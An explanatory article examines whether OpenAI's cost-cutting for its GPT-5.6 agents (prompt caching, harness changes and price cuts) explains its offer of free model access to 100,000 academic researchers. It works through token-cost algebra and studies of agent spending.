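# How OpenAI cut the cost of running its agents, and whether that pays for free access for 100,000 researchers

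## The free offer, the engineering post and the claim that connects them

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers gives university scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI announced the programme on 29 July 2026 and said it would eventually cover 100,000 people. On the same day, five OpenAI engineers published a technical post on how the company had made its newest models, the GPT-5.6 family, cheaper to run.

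By that evening, Constantin (2026) had linked the two announcements in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web. Constantin granted that they "look unrelated", but called the giveaway generous and the engineering post the explanation of how OpenAI can afford it. The giveaway and the cost-cutting "are the same strategy", Constantin wrote, because "cheaper inference is what lets OpenAI give the models away". Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as opposed to training it.

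The claim that cheaper inference lets OpenAI give the models away may well be right, but it is a fairly strong causal claim about a company's decision. It implies that without the savings, OpenAI would not have made the offer or would have made a smaller one. Hardly anyone would dispute the weaker claim that savings make any free service easier to afford.

### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised 10,000 seats in summer 2026 and an expansion to 100,000 through 2027. A seat is one researcher's account. The first seats went to places such as the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris. OpenAI said roughly 1.3 million people already use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week, so 100,000 seats would equal about one for every thirteen of them.

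Participants get three products. ChatGPT comes with higher usage limits than usual and an expanded version of "deep research", a feature that gathers material from hundreds of websites to answer a question. Codex writes and runs code, and ChatGPT Work handles longer office-style jobs such as preparing a grant application or reviewing the literature. All three run on GPT-5.6, which comes in three sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, lists Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. Researchers can also use Sol Pro, which OpenAI tuned for difficult queries and long-running tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what participants type or upload.

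Applicants must belong to a recognised, degree-granting college or university with a high level of research activity, and OpenAI opened the first round only to selected institutions. They verify their affiliation and describe their research and how they want to use the models. The University of Oklahoma's letter to staff, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), lists more detailed conditions as of that August. Applicants had to be faculty or postdoctoral researchers in an eligible scientific field, and had to identify a paper of their own posted to one of three preprint servers in the past three years. Students could not apply themselves but could join if an approved researcher invited them.

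Each approved researcher may invite up to four collaborators from the same institution, and these collaborators count toward the 100,000 total. If every approved researcher invites four, the 100,000 seats would cover 20,000 research groups, and the summer's 10,000 seats would cover 2,000. The University of Oklahoma told its staff that OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and would choose the first cohort by lottery.

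OpenAI told the news site Axios that participants would get a year of access, and the Oklahoma letter also gives the term as twelve months. Constantin wrote of free access "through 2027", but that date applies to the rollout, so a biologist who joined in August 2026 would get twelve free months rather than sixteen. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* is also the source of the best-known description of the offer, which OpenAI called roughly equivalent to the ChatGPT Pro account, which costs $200 a month. That is the list price, and OpenAI did not disclose what it spends to provide a seat.

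OpenAI has committed more than $250 million through 2027 to outside scientific research. That sum covers the programme, a $50 million initiative for research institutions called NextGenAI, and work with the US Department of Energy. OpenAI did not say how much of it goes to the free seats, or whether it counts them at list price or at cost.

Constantin was writing about these July terms. In November OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers and moved new grants to ChatGPT Plus, a smaller plan, as announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*.

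### One research task, step by step

Whether cheaper inference could pay for such a programme depends partly on what OpenAI's machines do when a researcher uses it. Suppose a marine biologist notices that the growth rates in a draft paper do not match the raw measurements. The biologist asks Codex to find the mistake, correct the analysis script and redraw the figure.

A language model cannot do this alone. It is a neural network that predicts the next token in a sequence. A token is a unit of text, often a piece of a word. A common short word is usually one token, while "phytoplankton" breaks into several. Providers charge by the token. To write a reply, the model predicts a token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* estimates that a reply of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes through the network. These passes and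 the processing of the incoming text are called inference, which occupies expensive chips in a data centre for as long as it runs.

The model produces only text. It cannot open the biologist's files, and it keeps no memory from one request to the next. A second piece of software, the harness, gives it access to files and a memory. According to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, an explainer based on conversations with the engineers behind OpenAI's post, the harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, records the results and repeats these steps until the task is done. Joe Gershenson, who leads harness engineering at OpenAI, told Hiner in *OpenAI's secret weapon underneath Codex* that the harness is "how the model interacts with the world".

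For the biologist's request, the rounds might go like this:

1. The harness gathers OpenAI's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (open a file, edit a file, run a command) and the biologist's message, and sends them off. The model's output is a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that asks for a list of the files in the folder.
2. The harness runs that command on the biologist's computer and adds the list to the record. The next output is a call to open the analysis script.
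3. With the script now in the record, the model calls for the first few hundred rows of raw data.
4. The rows show the trouble. The measuring device writes −999 whenever a reading fails, and the script has been averaging those values in with the real ones. The model outputs a corrected line of code, and the harness puts it into the file.
5. The model calls for a fresh run of the script, which redraws the figure.
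6. The harness adds the result of the run, and the model writes two sentences for the biologist on what was wrong.

A model that works this way, using tools over many steps, is an agent. The biologist asked one question, and the model handled six requests. Everything available to the model during a request is its context, which here grows with each request. At the first request, the context holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and one message. By the sixth, it also holds the file list, the script, several hundred rows of numbers, the edit and the output of the run. The model retains nothing between requests, so all of this has to be available to it again when it writes the last two sentences, although most of it has not changed since the previous request.

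Six rounds is a small job. OpenAI's engineers gave the example of a task with 30 requests, where one wasted second per request, harmless in a chat, adds up to half a minute. ByteByteGo said heavy tasks may take more than 100 requests. Computing work also adds up with each request, so a free account with agents gives a researcher who uses them much more than a free chatbot would. It is hard to tell how many researchers will use them. OpenAI looked at scientific requests over a month in June and July and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Among the top fifth of users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among the rest.

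### The engineering post and the missing link

OpenAI's technical post, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), is by Gershenson, Matthew Ferrari, Phil Tillet, Ahmed Ibrahim and Steve Coffey. It attributes the savings to changes at three levels. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to take a more direct path through a task, so they get more done per token. The inference team found ways to produce more tokens from the same hardware, in part by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chips. The harness, which Codex and ChatGPT Work share, now avoids much of the repetition that the biologist's six rounds would otherwise involve. The post covers the first level briefly and is mostly about the other two.

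The engineering post does not mention academic researchers or a free programme. The programme's announcement contains nothing about serving cost, the money a provider spends on hardware, power and operation to answer requests. Its only remark on a model's efficiency is half a sentence recommending Terra for everyday research, with no link to the decision to give access away. OpenAI instead argued there that a handful of firms and rich laboratories should not have the gains from the most advanced AI to themselves, and that feedback from researchers would help it improve the models. The causal link between the two posts is therefore Constantin's own deduction.

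The engineers come closest to connecting the savings with the free offer in their last sentence, where they look forward to passing the savings on to users and customers as "more widely available, cost-efficient intelligence". Near the start, they also call efficiency central to spreading the technology's benefits to everyone. Free access for scientists would fit either statement, but so would lower prices or looser limits for existing subscribers.

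Still, the deduction has some support, because the products in the free programme are the ones the engineers worked on. A participant who opens Codex or ChatGPT Work is using the improved harness and a GPT-5.6 model on the improved inference system, so whatever OpenAI saved per task, it saves on the free seats too. This overlap doesn't establish whether the savings were large enough, or came early enough in OpenAI's planning, to have been the deciding factor in the free offer.

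Other journalists covering the same events at the time suggested different motives. Hiner, who interviewed OpenAI's engineers and product leads for the newsletter The Deep View, presented the efficiency work as a response to businesses alarmed by their bills; early in 2026 some developers had been spending $20,000 a month on tokens. He did not mention academics. SiliconANGLE covered the free programme without mentioning the efficiency work and suggested that it might lead to sales, since the first participants' colleagues might later buy subscriptions or build software on OpenAI's paid interface. Both explanations are compatible with Constantin's, because a company can cut costs to keep its business customers and then find that it can afford a giveaway with some marketing value.

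OpenAI does link the savings to one use, lower prices. On 30 July, a day after both posts, it lowered the prices of two GPT-5.6 models that had been on sale for three weeks. It attributed the cut to more efficient serving, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Axios noted that cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices, so efficiency was probably not the only reason even for this cut.

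## Cost per token and cost per task

On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, but left Sol's unchanged. Yet its announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), credited the rewritten chip code with helping to make Sol 20% cheaper to serve. Sol's price fell on 21 August, by 20% for input and a third for output, in a promotion that AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said would last at least three months.

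People use "token cost" loosely for three different amounts. The list price is what a developer pays OpenAI for a million tokens. The serving cost, which OpenAI does not publish, is what it spends to process them. The cost of a finished task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the list price for the customer, or by the serving cost for OpenAI. Researchers with free access pay nothing, so the cost of the giveaway depends on OpenAI's expense, but nearly all the published figures are for customers' bills.

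List prices are a poor guide to serving costs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy behind inference, compared prices from April 2026 and found that Chinese and US vendors' prices for output tokens differed by a factor of roughly 3 to 30. Cheaper infrastructure could explain some of that difference, but so could quality, subsidies or business strategy, and the comparison cannot separate them. Luna's price fell to a fifth of its original level in the three weeks after launch. The cost of running the model is unlikely to have fallen that much in that time, so either the launch price left a wide margin or the new one leaves very little.

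The price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost per task. In September OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as for Sol. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that an average coding task cost only about 15% more with Astra, because Astra used a third as many tokens. Failed attempts also add to the cost. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, divides everything spent on a kind of work, including retries and human review, by the number of tasks that met the required standard. By that measure, an agent that spends $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per success.

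### Why an agent's input grows so fast

The model needed the whole history again for each request in the biologist's six rounds. This repetition makes long tasks expensive, and we can calculate the added cost with a little algebra.

Call the starting prompt P tokens: the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message. Suppose each step adds d tokens to the history, made up of the model's output and whatever the tool returned. The first request then contains P tokens, the next P + d, the one after that P + 2d, and request number n contains P + (n − 1)d. Adding them up gives

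total input = nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

The expression n(n − 1)/2 is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. It grows with the square of the number of requests because each request includes all the tokens added before it.

An agent that makes 30 requests, the figure OpenAI's engineers used, might start with a prompt of 20,000 tokens and add 3,000 at each step. Over the whole job, the starting prompt contributes 30 × 20,000 = 600,000 input tokens and the growing history contributes 3,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 29) = 1,305,000, for a total of 1,905,000. That is nearly 18 times the 107,000 tokens in the last request, which includes all the earlier text. Doubling the job to 60 requests raises the total to 6,510,000, or 3.4 times as much.

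In July, Sol's list price was $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those rates, with no discount for repeated input, the input costs $9.53. If 500 of the 3,000 tokens added at each step are the model's own output, the task produces 15,000 output tokens, which cost another 45 cents. Output is therefore less than 5% of the $9.98 total, even though it costs six times as much per token. If the model also generated 1,500 tokens of reasoning per request before acting, the task would cost another $1.35.

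The same $9.98 task would have cost $7.92 after the August cut. In October, Amplifying listed a successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 and $10. The task would have cost $3.96 at those prices if the successor used the same number of tokens.

Hardly any customer would have paid $9.98, because prompt caching lets OpenAI reuse its earlier work on the repeated text and charge much less for it. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) reconstructed 600 published coding-agent runs and simulated an almost perfect cache. The cache covered 98.6% of the input tokens, and ignoring it overstated the cost of a run about sevenfold. The $9.98 is better read as a measure of how much repeated text there is to save on.

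The example's size is realistic, though real coding agents tend to take more and smaller steps. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports an accumulated total of about a million tokens per software issue. In Kumar and Pandey's runs, the median number of requests ranged from 60 to 134, depending on the model and harness, while the median tool result was under 300 tokens. A long run uses many tokens even when each step is small. With the same starting prompt, 100 requests that add only 500 tokens each total 4,475,000 input tokens.

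### Which savings matter most

Savings can come from several parts of the formula. The model can finish in fewer steps or write less at each one. The harness can send a shorter prompt, and caching can avoid reprocessing the part that repeats. The provider can also make each token cheaper to process without changing the token count. These savings multiply, so a task with 30% fewer tokens, each 20% cheaper to process, costs 44% less to serve.

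A 20% reduction is worth very different amounts depending on where in the 30-request example it falls:

| Change | Total input tokens | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 1,905,000 | – |
| 24 requests instead of 30 | 1,308,000 | 31% |
| 2,400 tokens added per step instead of 3,000 | 1,644,000 | 14% |
| Starting prompt of 16,000 tokens instead of 20,000 | 1,785,000 | 6% |

Removing requests helps most because each request includes a full copy of the history. Kumar and Pandey found the same pattern in real runs, even after allowing for caching. The number of requests explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. Some of that is true by construction, since a run with more requests will almost always cost more. They also did not show that an agent could make fewer requests and still succeed as often.

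There is some evidence that agents could do without quite a few of the tokens they use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. An average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, mostly because of input. Among the four attempts at a problem, the second-cheapest succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but spending more than that brought no further gain. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, a 2026 analysis of 2,000 agent runs, reports even plainer waste, with agents that went on revising a program after it had passed every test.

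How much input outweighs output depends on the agent's design. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatDev, in which several agents pass a program through stages such as design, coding and review. Input made up 53.9% of the tokens, and reasoning and other output made up the rest. A single agent in a long loop, which is closer to how Codex works, repeats far more input.

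Some models also use fewer tokens than others. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.2 opened fewer files and repeated themselves less. Bai and colleagues checked whether the models that used fewer tokens were just giving up on hard problems. The ranking stayed much the same on the 230 problems that every model solved and on the 100 that none did, so token efficiency looks like a trait of the model. If it is, a developer can plausibly train for it.

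### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-5.6

OpenAI said GPT-5.6 takes a more direct path because the company trained it for economy as well as success. It did not explain how it weighed the two goals against each other, or how much of the saving came from this training. It offered three comparisons, which measure different things.

In its boldest comparison, OpenAI put Sol, at its maximum reasoning setting, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, for less than half the cost. The index averages scores on three sets of software tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines cost as the average cost of a task at the provider's prices per token, so the figure measures what the customer pays, not what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on chips and power.

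Even as a statement about bills, the engineers' claim of "less than half" on 29 July overstated the saving at the time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) confirmed that Sol led the index with 80 points, but put its cost per task only about 40% below Fable 5's. OpenAI's own launch page of 9 July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), described the cost as "about one-third less". A week later, Friar gave a figure of 36.2% for one of the three sets of tasks.

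The engineers may have had a different index in mind. For Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index, its *Opus 5* (2026) gives a cost per task of $1.04 for Sol, well under half the $2.75 for Fable 5. (The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives $1.54 for Sol, which would be 56%.) But Sol scored one point lower than Fable 5 on that index, so it did not outperform Fable 5. On the coding index, OpenAI's statement probably became true after Sol's August price cut, which would have reduced its cost from about 60% of Fable 5's to between 40% and 48%. In September the programmer Simon Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as saying that GPT-6 Astra cost about the same per coding task as Sol and less than half as much as Fable 5.

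The choice of rival also favored Sol slightly. Five days before the engineers' post, Artificial Analysis had ranked Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 joint first on the coding index.

OpenAI said that Terra matches the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, on intelligence benchmarks at half the list price per token. The scores on its launch page support this, with Terra at 55 and GPT-5.5 at 54.8 on the Intelligence Index, and at 77.4 and 76.4 on the coding index. GPT-5.5 still leads on some tests, such as the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Halving the price of a token halves the cost of a task only if Terra uses the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis found that all three GPT-5.6 models offered better value per task than GPT-5.5. It also found that Terra was never the best value, because for every Terra setting, some setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost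 or matched its score for less.

OpenAI's statement that Luna was "priced 80% less than the cost of Sol" also compares prices, despite the word "cost". Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, exactly a fifth of Sol's rates. In this case the cost per task was also about 80% lower than with Sol, at 21 cents for an Intelligence Index task. OpenAI's statement was out of date within a day, when new prices put Luna 96% below Sol.

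None of these comparisons shows how much OpenAI's own expense fell. The useful baseline for that is the model it was serving before, and the evidence on tokens against that baseline is mixed. Artificial Analysis counted 15,000 output tokens per Intelligence Index task for Sol, which it called a slight improvement on GPT-5.5's 16,000, though Sol also scored four points higher. The number of requests may have fallen further. Fabian Hedin, co-founder of the app-building company Lovable, reported about 25% fewer steps than with the prior model and 35–48% fewer tool calls. In the formula, a 25% cut in requests, from 40 to 30, reduces the input by 39%. But Hedin's figures are one customer's testimonial, published on OpenAI's launch page.

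Sol does seem to take fewer steps than rival models. *OpenAI GPT 5.6 vs Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by Composio, which sells tool connections for agents, reports that Sol and Fable 5 each solved 69% of the tasks in a test at their high setting. Sol took 37 steps and cost $3.47 per task, while Fable 5 took 59 steps and cost $9.18. On a set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 45 turns for Sol and 60 each for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra took only 24 but scored lower than Sol, so a model can probably take too few turns.

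### Predicting what a task will cost

Even with an efficient model, it is hard to predict how many tokens a task will take. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four attempts at a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experienced programmers' estimates of difficulty helped only a little. Of the tasks they expected to take a person more than an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes.

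The models were poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run preliminary commands, then had it estimate how many tokens it would need to fix the fault, without fixing it. The correlation between estimated and actual use never rose above 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens, which accumulate as the agent works. For two older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task. For GPT-5.2, it cost less than 6% as much.

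*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a cheap trial measurement that may improve forecasts of what a new task will cost. It also finds that more careful instructions could substantially reduce token use on some tasks.

For now, the uncertainty is a problem for anyone who offers agents at a flat rate. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit chatbots because a typical user uses a predictable and limited number of tokens, and that this assumption fails for agents. Free access is a flat rate of zero, so the researcher has no bill to watch and OpenAI bears the cost of every long run, up to whatever usage limit it sets.

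## Sending less text and reprocessing less of it

OpenAI's engineers changed the harness to reduce the work of processing the agent's repeated input. They kept unneeded text out of the context and arranged the rest so that the servers could reuse their earlier work on it. These aims sometimes conflict, because shortening old text can force the servers to reprocess everything after it.

### Keeping text out of the context

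Before the biologist in the earlier example types anything, the context contains a definition of every tool the model can call, including its name, purpose and arguments. An agent needs only a few tools to open files and run commands, but many people also connect theirs to email, databases or project software, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools to a model. A Codex session can then have hundreds of tools, according to ByteByteGo, many of which go unused.

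OpenAI's answer is deferred discovery, where the prompt initially contains only the core tools and a search tool. When a task needs another tool, the model outputs a few keywords, such as "list deployments", and the harness finds the matching definition in its catalogue and adds it to the context. If there were 200 of these additional tools and each definition took 150 tokens, including them all from the start would add 30,000 tokens to every request. That is more than the whole starting prompt in the 30-request example, and a 30-request task would include them 30 times.

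The lookup uses BM25, a long-established formula for ranking documents by keyword. It scores each tool's description by the search words the description contains. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula corrects for the description's length. Because BM25 matches words rather than meanings, a search for "deployments" can miss a tool whose description mentions only "releases". The model can then try another word, but that takes another request. OpenAI's engineers told ByteByteGo that they preferred BM25 to a search by meaning because extra machinery around a capable model often adds complexity without adding value.

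Tool results can be much longer than tool definitions. The harness cuts each result off at 10,000 tokens unless the model requests a different limit. Without this cap, a command that printed a 60,000-token log would leave the whole log in the context for the rest of the task. Very long contexts also cost more per token. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists double the input price for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

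But a cap can leave out data the agent needs. The biologist's agent found the fault because a −999 appeared in the first few hundred rows of data. If the first −999 had been in row 20,000, a capped result would have omitted it, and the agent would have needed more requests to find it.

The harness can also shorten the text that enters the context. Schema compaction strips the descriptions from an oversized tool definition and collapses its nested parts until it fits a token budget. It keeps the argument names because the model needs them to write a valid call. Conversation compaction replaces a long history with a short summary, but generating the summary costs money, and it may omit a detail that matters later.

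Code Mode goes further by reducing the number of requests, which saves the most in the growth formula. Suppose the biologist asks whether ten other data files contain the same −999 values. In the ordinary loop, the model calls for one file at a time, which takes ten requests and puts ten sets of rows into the context. In Code Mode, the model writes one short JavaScript program in which every tool is available as a function. The harness runs the program, which opens all ten files at once, counts the −999s and returns ten numbers, so the rows never enter the context.

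If one program replaced ten of the requests in the 30-request task, the total input would fall 45%, from 1,905,000 tokens to 1,050,000. But this works only when the steps in between need no judgement. In the original task, a program that returned only the average of the data would have hidden the −999s.

### Why a cached prompt has to match from the first token

However well the harness trims the context, a lot of text stays in it from one request to the next. Prompt caching saves the servers from processing that text again each time. When a model processes text, it calculates sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at every layer of the network, and uses them to process later tokens. The cache stores the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt. If the next request begins with the same tokens, the servers load the stored numbers and process only the new text at the end.

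The match has to run token by token from the start because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Suppose the biologist writes near the top of the instructions that −999 marks a failed reading. The numbers the network calculates for each −999 in the data rows then reflect that instruction. If someone deletes the instruction, the rows still contain the same characters, but their stored numbers are wrong. The servers can keep the numbers for everything before the change, because those tokens don't depend on later text, but they have to recalculate everything after it.

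A change near the top of the prompt is therefore much more expensive than a change near the end, so OpenAI's harness adds new messages and tool results at the end of the history and changes nothing earlier. If the biologist switches to another folder halfway through, the harness adds a message about the new folder and leaves the earlier message in place, as OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201* explains. The harness keeps permission settings, such as whether the agent may run commands without asking, out of the tool definitions and applies them when a tool runs. With deferred discovery, newly discovered tools also go at the end of the context, so they don't disturb what the servers have already stored, according to OpenAI's reference guide to caching.

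Tools also need a fixed order. Their definitions come near the front of the prompt, ahead of the developer's instructions and the conversation, so swapping two of them spoils the match for nearly everything else. Codex once kept its MCP tools in a hash map, a data structure that finds items quickly but does not guarantee the order in which it lists them. Ten tools can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders. When the order changed between requests, the match failed near the top and the servers reprocessed the conversation. The results would not have revealed the problem, because the model still had the same tools and still finished its tasks. *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic* (Park, 2025) solved it in August 2025 by sorting the tools by name.

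### The 30-request task with caching

By the last request of the 30-request task, the context contains 107,000 tokens, each of which is new only in the first request that includes it. With perfect caching, the servers process those 107,000 tokens as new input once and reuse stored work for the other 1,798,000 of the 1,905,000 input tokens across all 30 requests.

In July, Sol's cached input cost $0.50 per million tokens, a tenth of the ordinary rate, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. New input cost slightly more than usual. Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for tokens that it processes and saves to the cache, which came to $6.25 per million for Sol. The input for the task therefore cost

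107,000 × $6.25 per million + 1,798,000 × $0.50 per million = $0.67 + $0.90 = $1.57

instead of $9.53. With 45 cents of output, the total was $2.02 rather than $9.98. The table adds the prices from August and those that OpenAI listed in October for GPT-6.1 Sol, assuming the newer model used the same number of tokens.

| Prices | New input | Repeated input | Output | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
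| Sol in July, no caching | $0.54 | $8.99 | $0.45 | $9.98 |
| Sol in July, perfect caching | $0.67 | $0.90 | $0.45 | $2.02 |
| Sol from 21 August, perfect caching | $0.54 | $0.72 | $0.30 | $1.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in October, perfect caching | $0.27 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.60 |

Rows may be a cent off because of rounding. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal rate for cached input, so the 1,798,000 repeated tokens cost less than the 107,000 new ones.

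InfoQ (2026), summarising a post by an OpenAI engineer, said caching makes the cost of a conversation grow linearly rather than quadratically. That is about right for the new text the servers have to process, which rises from 107,000 tokens to 197,000 when the task doubles from 30 requests to 60. The input bill grows faster, from $1.57 to $4.39 at July prices, or 2.8 times, because the customer also pays a little for every repeated token. Caching makes long tasks far cheaper, but making fewer requests is still the best way to save. Even with caching, cutting the 30 requests to 24 takes 26% off the input bill.

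These are list prices, but the discount for cached input probably reflects some saving in serving cost. The discount rose from 50% on GPT-4o to 75% on GPT-4.1 and 90% on GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has attributed the increases to more efficient inference.

Those older discounts also matter for The Next Web's argument, because caching is by far the largest saving in the example and OpenAI had it long before July 2026. Park's fix to the tool order was almost a year old by then, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the post that InfoQ summarised, had described the Codex design in January. The move from $9.98 to $2.02 therefore can't explain any change between the spring and the summer that made a giveaway affordable. OpenAI may have raised its cache hit rate in the meantime, but it has not published the rate for either date.

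### Where caching falls short

Real caches reuse fewer tokens than a perfect one would. By default, OpenAI guarantees to keep a stored prompt for only 30 minutes, although it may keep it longer. If the biologist takes an hour for lunch after the thirtieth request, OpenAI may have to process all 107,000 tokens again for the next one, at a cost of 67 cents instead of 5. The request also has to reach a machine that holds the stored numbers. One of OpenAI's coding customers raised its share of cached tokens from 60% to 87% by labelling related requests, which made them more likely to reach the same machine.

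Some developers had worse trouble with GPT-5.6. In a forum thread, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, one reported no cache matches at all for an application that put different questions after the same 40,000 tokens of background. This probably has to do with where OpenAI saves the prompt. By default, GPT-5.6 saves it at the end of the latest message, so when the question changes, there may be no saved copy that ends where the background does. Developers can mark a better place to save it. Agents largely avoid the problem because each of their requests extends the previous one. In another thread, *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, a developer complained about caching on the previous model but wrote that it worked reliably when each request extended the last.

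Failed matches also cost more under the new prices. If a fault like the hash-map bug broke the match on all 30 requests, the input would cost $11.91, more than with no caching, because every token would incur the higher rate for saving it.

Compaction breaks the match because it replaces old text with a summary. Suppose that after 30 requests the harness condenses the 87,000 tokens of history into 5,000. At July prices, this costs about 23 cents: 5 cents for the cached context, 15 cents for writing the summary and 3 cents for saving it. Each later request includes 82,000 fewer cached tokens, which saves 4 cents, so compaction pays for itself only if the task continues for about six more requests. Without caching, it would pay for itself in two requests.

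Caching reduces the value of deferred discovery for the same reason. Those 30,000 tokens of tool definitions would add $4.50 to the task without caching, but only 62 cents with it. The savings from trimming and caching overlap, so adding up what each would save alone overstates the total.

### Changes that save time more than money

Requests from the harness go first to the API, software that checks who is sending them, enforces usage limits and converts text into tokens. The API runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), while the model runs on far more expensive graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI made several changes to the API, most of which mainly shorten the user's wait.

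The harness used to open a new connection for every request and send the complete history over it. To deliver the result of the twentieth tool call, it also uploaded the original prompt and the previous nineteen calls and their results. Codex now uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, and sends only the new items with a reference to the previous response. The server rebuilds the full context from its own copy.

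Engineering Leadership reports that this made tasks roughly 40% faster from start to finish. That figure seems to be for favourable cases, since OpenAI's technical documentation, *WebSocket Mode*, gives it as "up to roughly 40%" for runs with 20 or more tool calls. The change also predates July, since Yu and Nathan (2026) presented it in April in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, as a way to cut the minutes users spend waiting for Codex.

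With a WebSocket, the harness in the 30-request task would upload 107,000 tokens' worth of text instead of 1,905,000. The model's context is equally long either way, so this doesn't lower the token bill. But it does let the API keep the earlier conversation as tokens and tokenise only the new text. That saves OpenAI some money on CPU work, though probably little compared with the cost of the GPUs.

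OpenAI also changed when its API runs safety checks. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, examine each prompt for dangerous content such as instructions for biological weapons. They now run while the main model processes the prompt instead of before it starts. For some models, the API starts sending the reply immediately and cuts it off if a check fails, but for more sensitive models it holds the reply until the checks pass. Users wait less, but OpenAI runs just as many checks as before. It may spend slightly more on GPUs, because the main model now does some work on requests that a classifier then blocks.

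OpenAI saved time and hardware by moving traffic to newer processors. It had discovered that machines with the same label contained two generations of Intel chips. Those with the older chips took about 20% longer to produce the first token of a reply and used about twice as much CPU capacity for the same work.

Prompt caching saves time and GPU work. In OpenAI's test of 2,300 prompts, caching made the first token of the reply arrive 7% sooner for the shortest prompts and 67% sooner for prompts of 150,000 tokens or more. A faster connection, by contrast, probably frees very little GPU time, because OpenAI's GPUs can serve other customers while one researcher's harness uploads a file.

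### What happened when others removed tokens

OpenAI doesn't say how much money its harness changes save. In the July post, it gave percentages for some of its inference work, but for the harness it mentioned only "high overall prompt-cache hit rates". The best evidence on these savings therefore comes from experiments on other agents.

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested whether shorter tool results make an agent cheaper to run. The researchers gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 103 tasks from seven code repositories, using three Claude models. Each task ran on Claude Code alone and with each of three add-ons, in random order and from identical copies of the files. RTK compresses the output of commands. RTK-ML also ranks search results by relevance and passes on a condensed list. Headroom rewrites the agent's requests before they reach Anthropic's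 servers. The researchers analysed 2,848 of the 2,908 runs and measured cost by what Anthropic charged.

RTK-ML removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results, but the bill rose by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). RTK removed only 1.3% and the bill fell by 2.7%, although that saving was uncertain on the tasks set aside for confirmation. Headroom raised the bill by 48.4%. All four set-ups completed between 96% and 98% of the tasks. Weinberger and Hozez work for PointFive, and RTK-ML was the company's own experimental build, as they note in its summary, *Token reduction is not cost reduction* (2026). The RTK-ML result is easier to believe because it counts against their own software.

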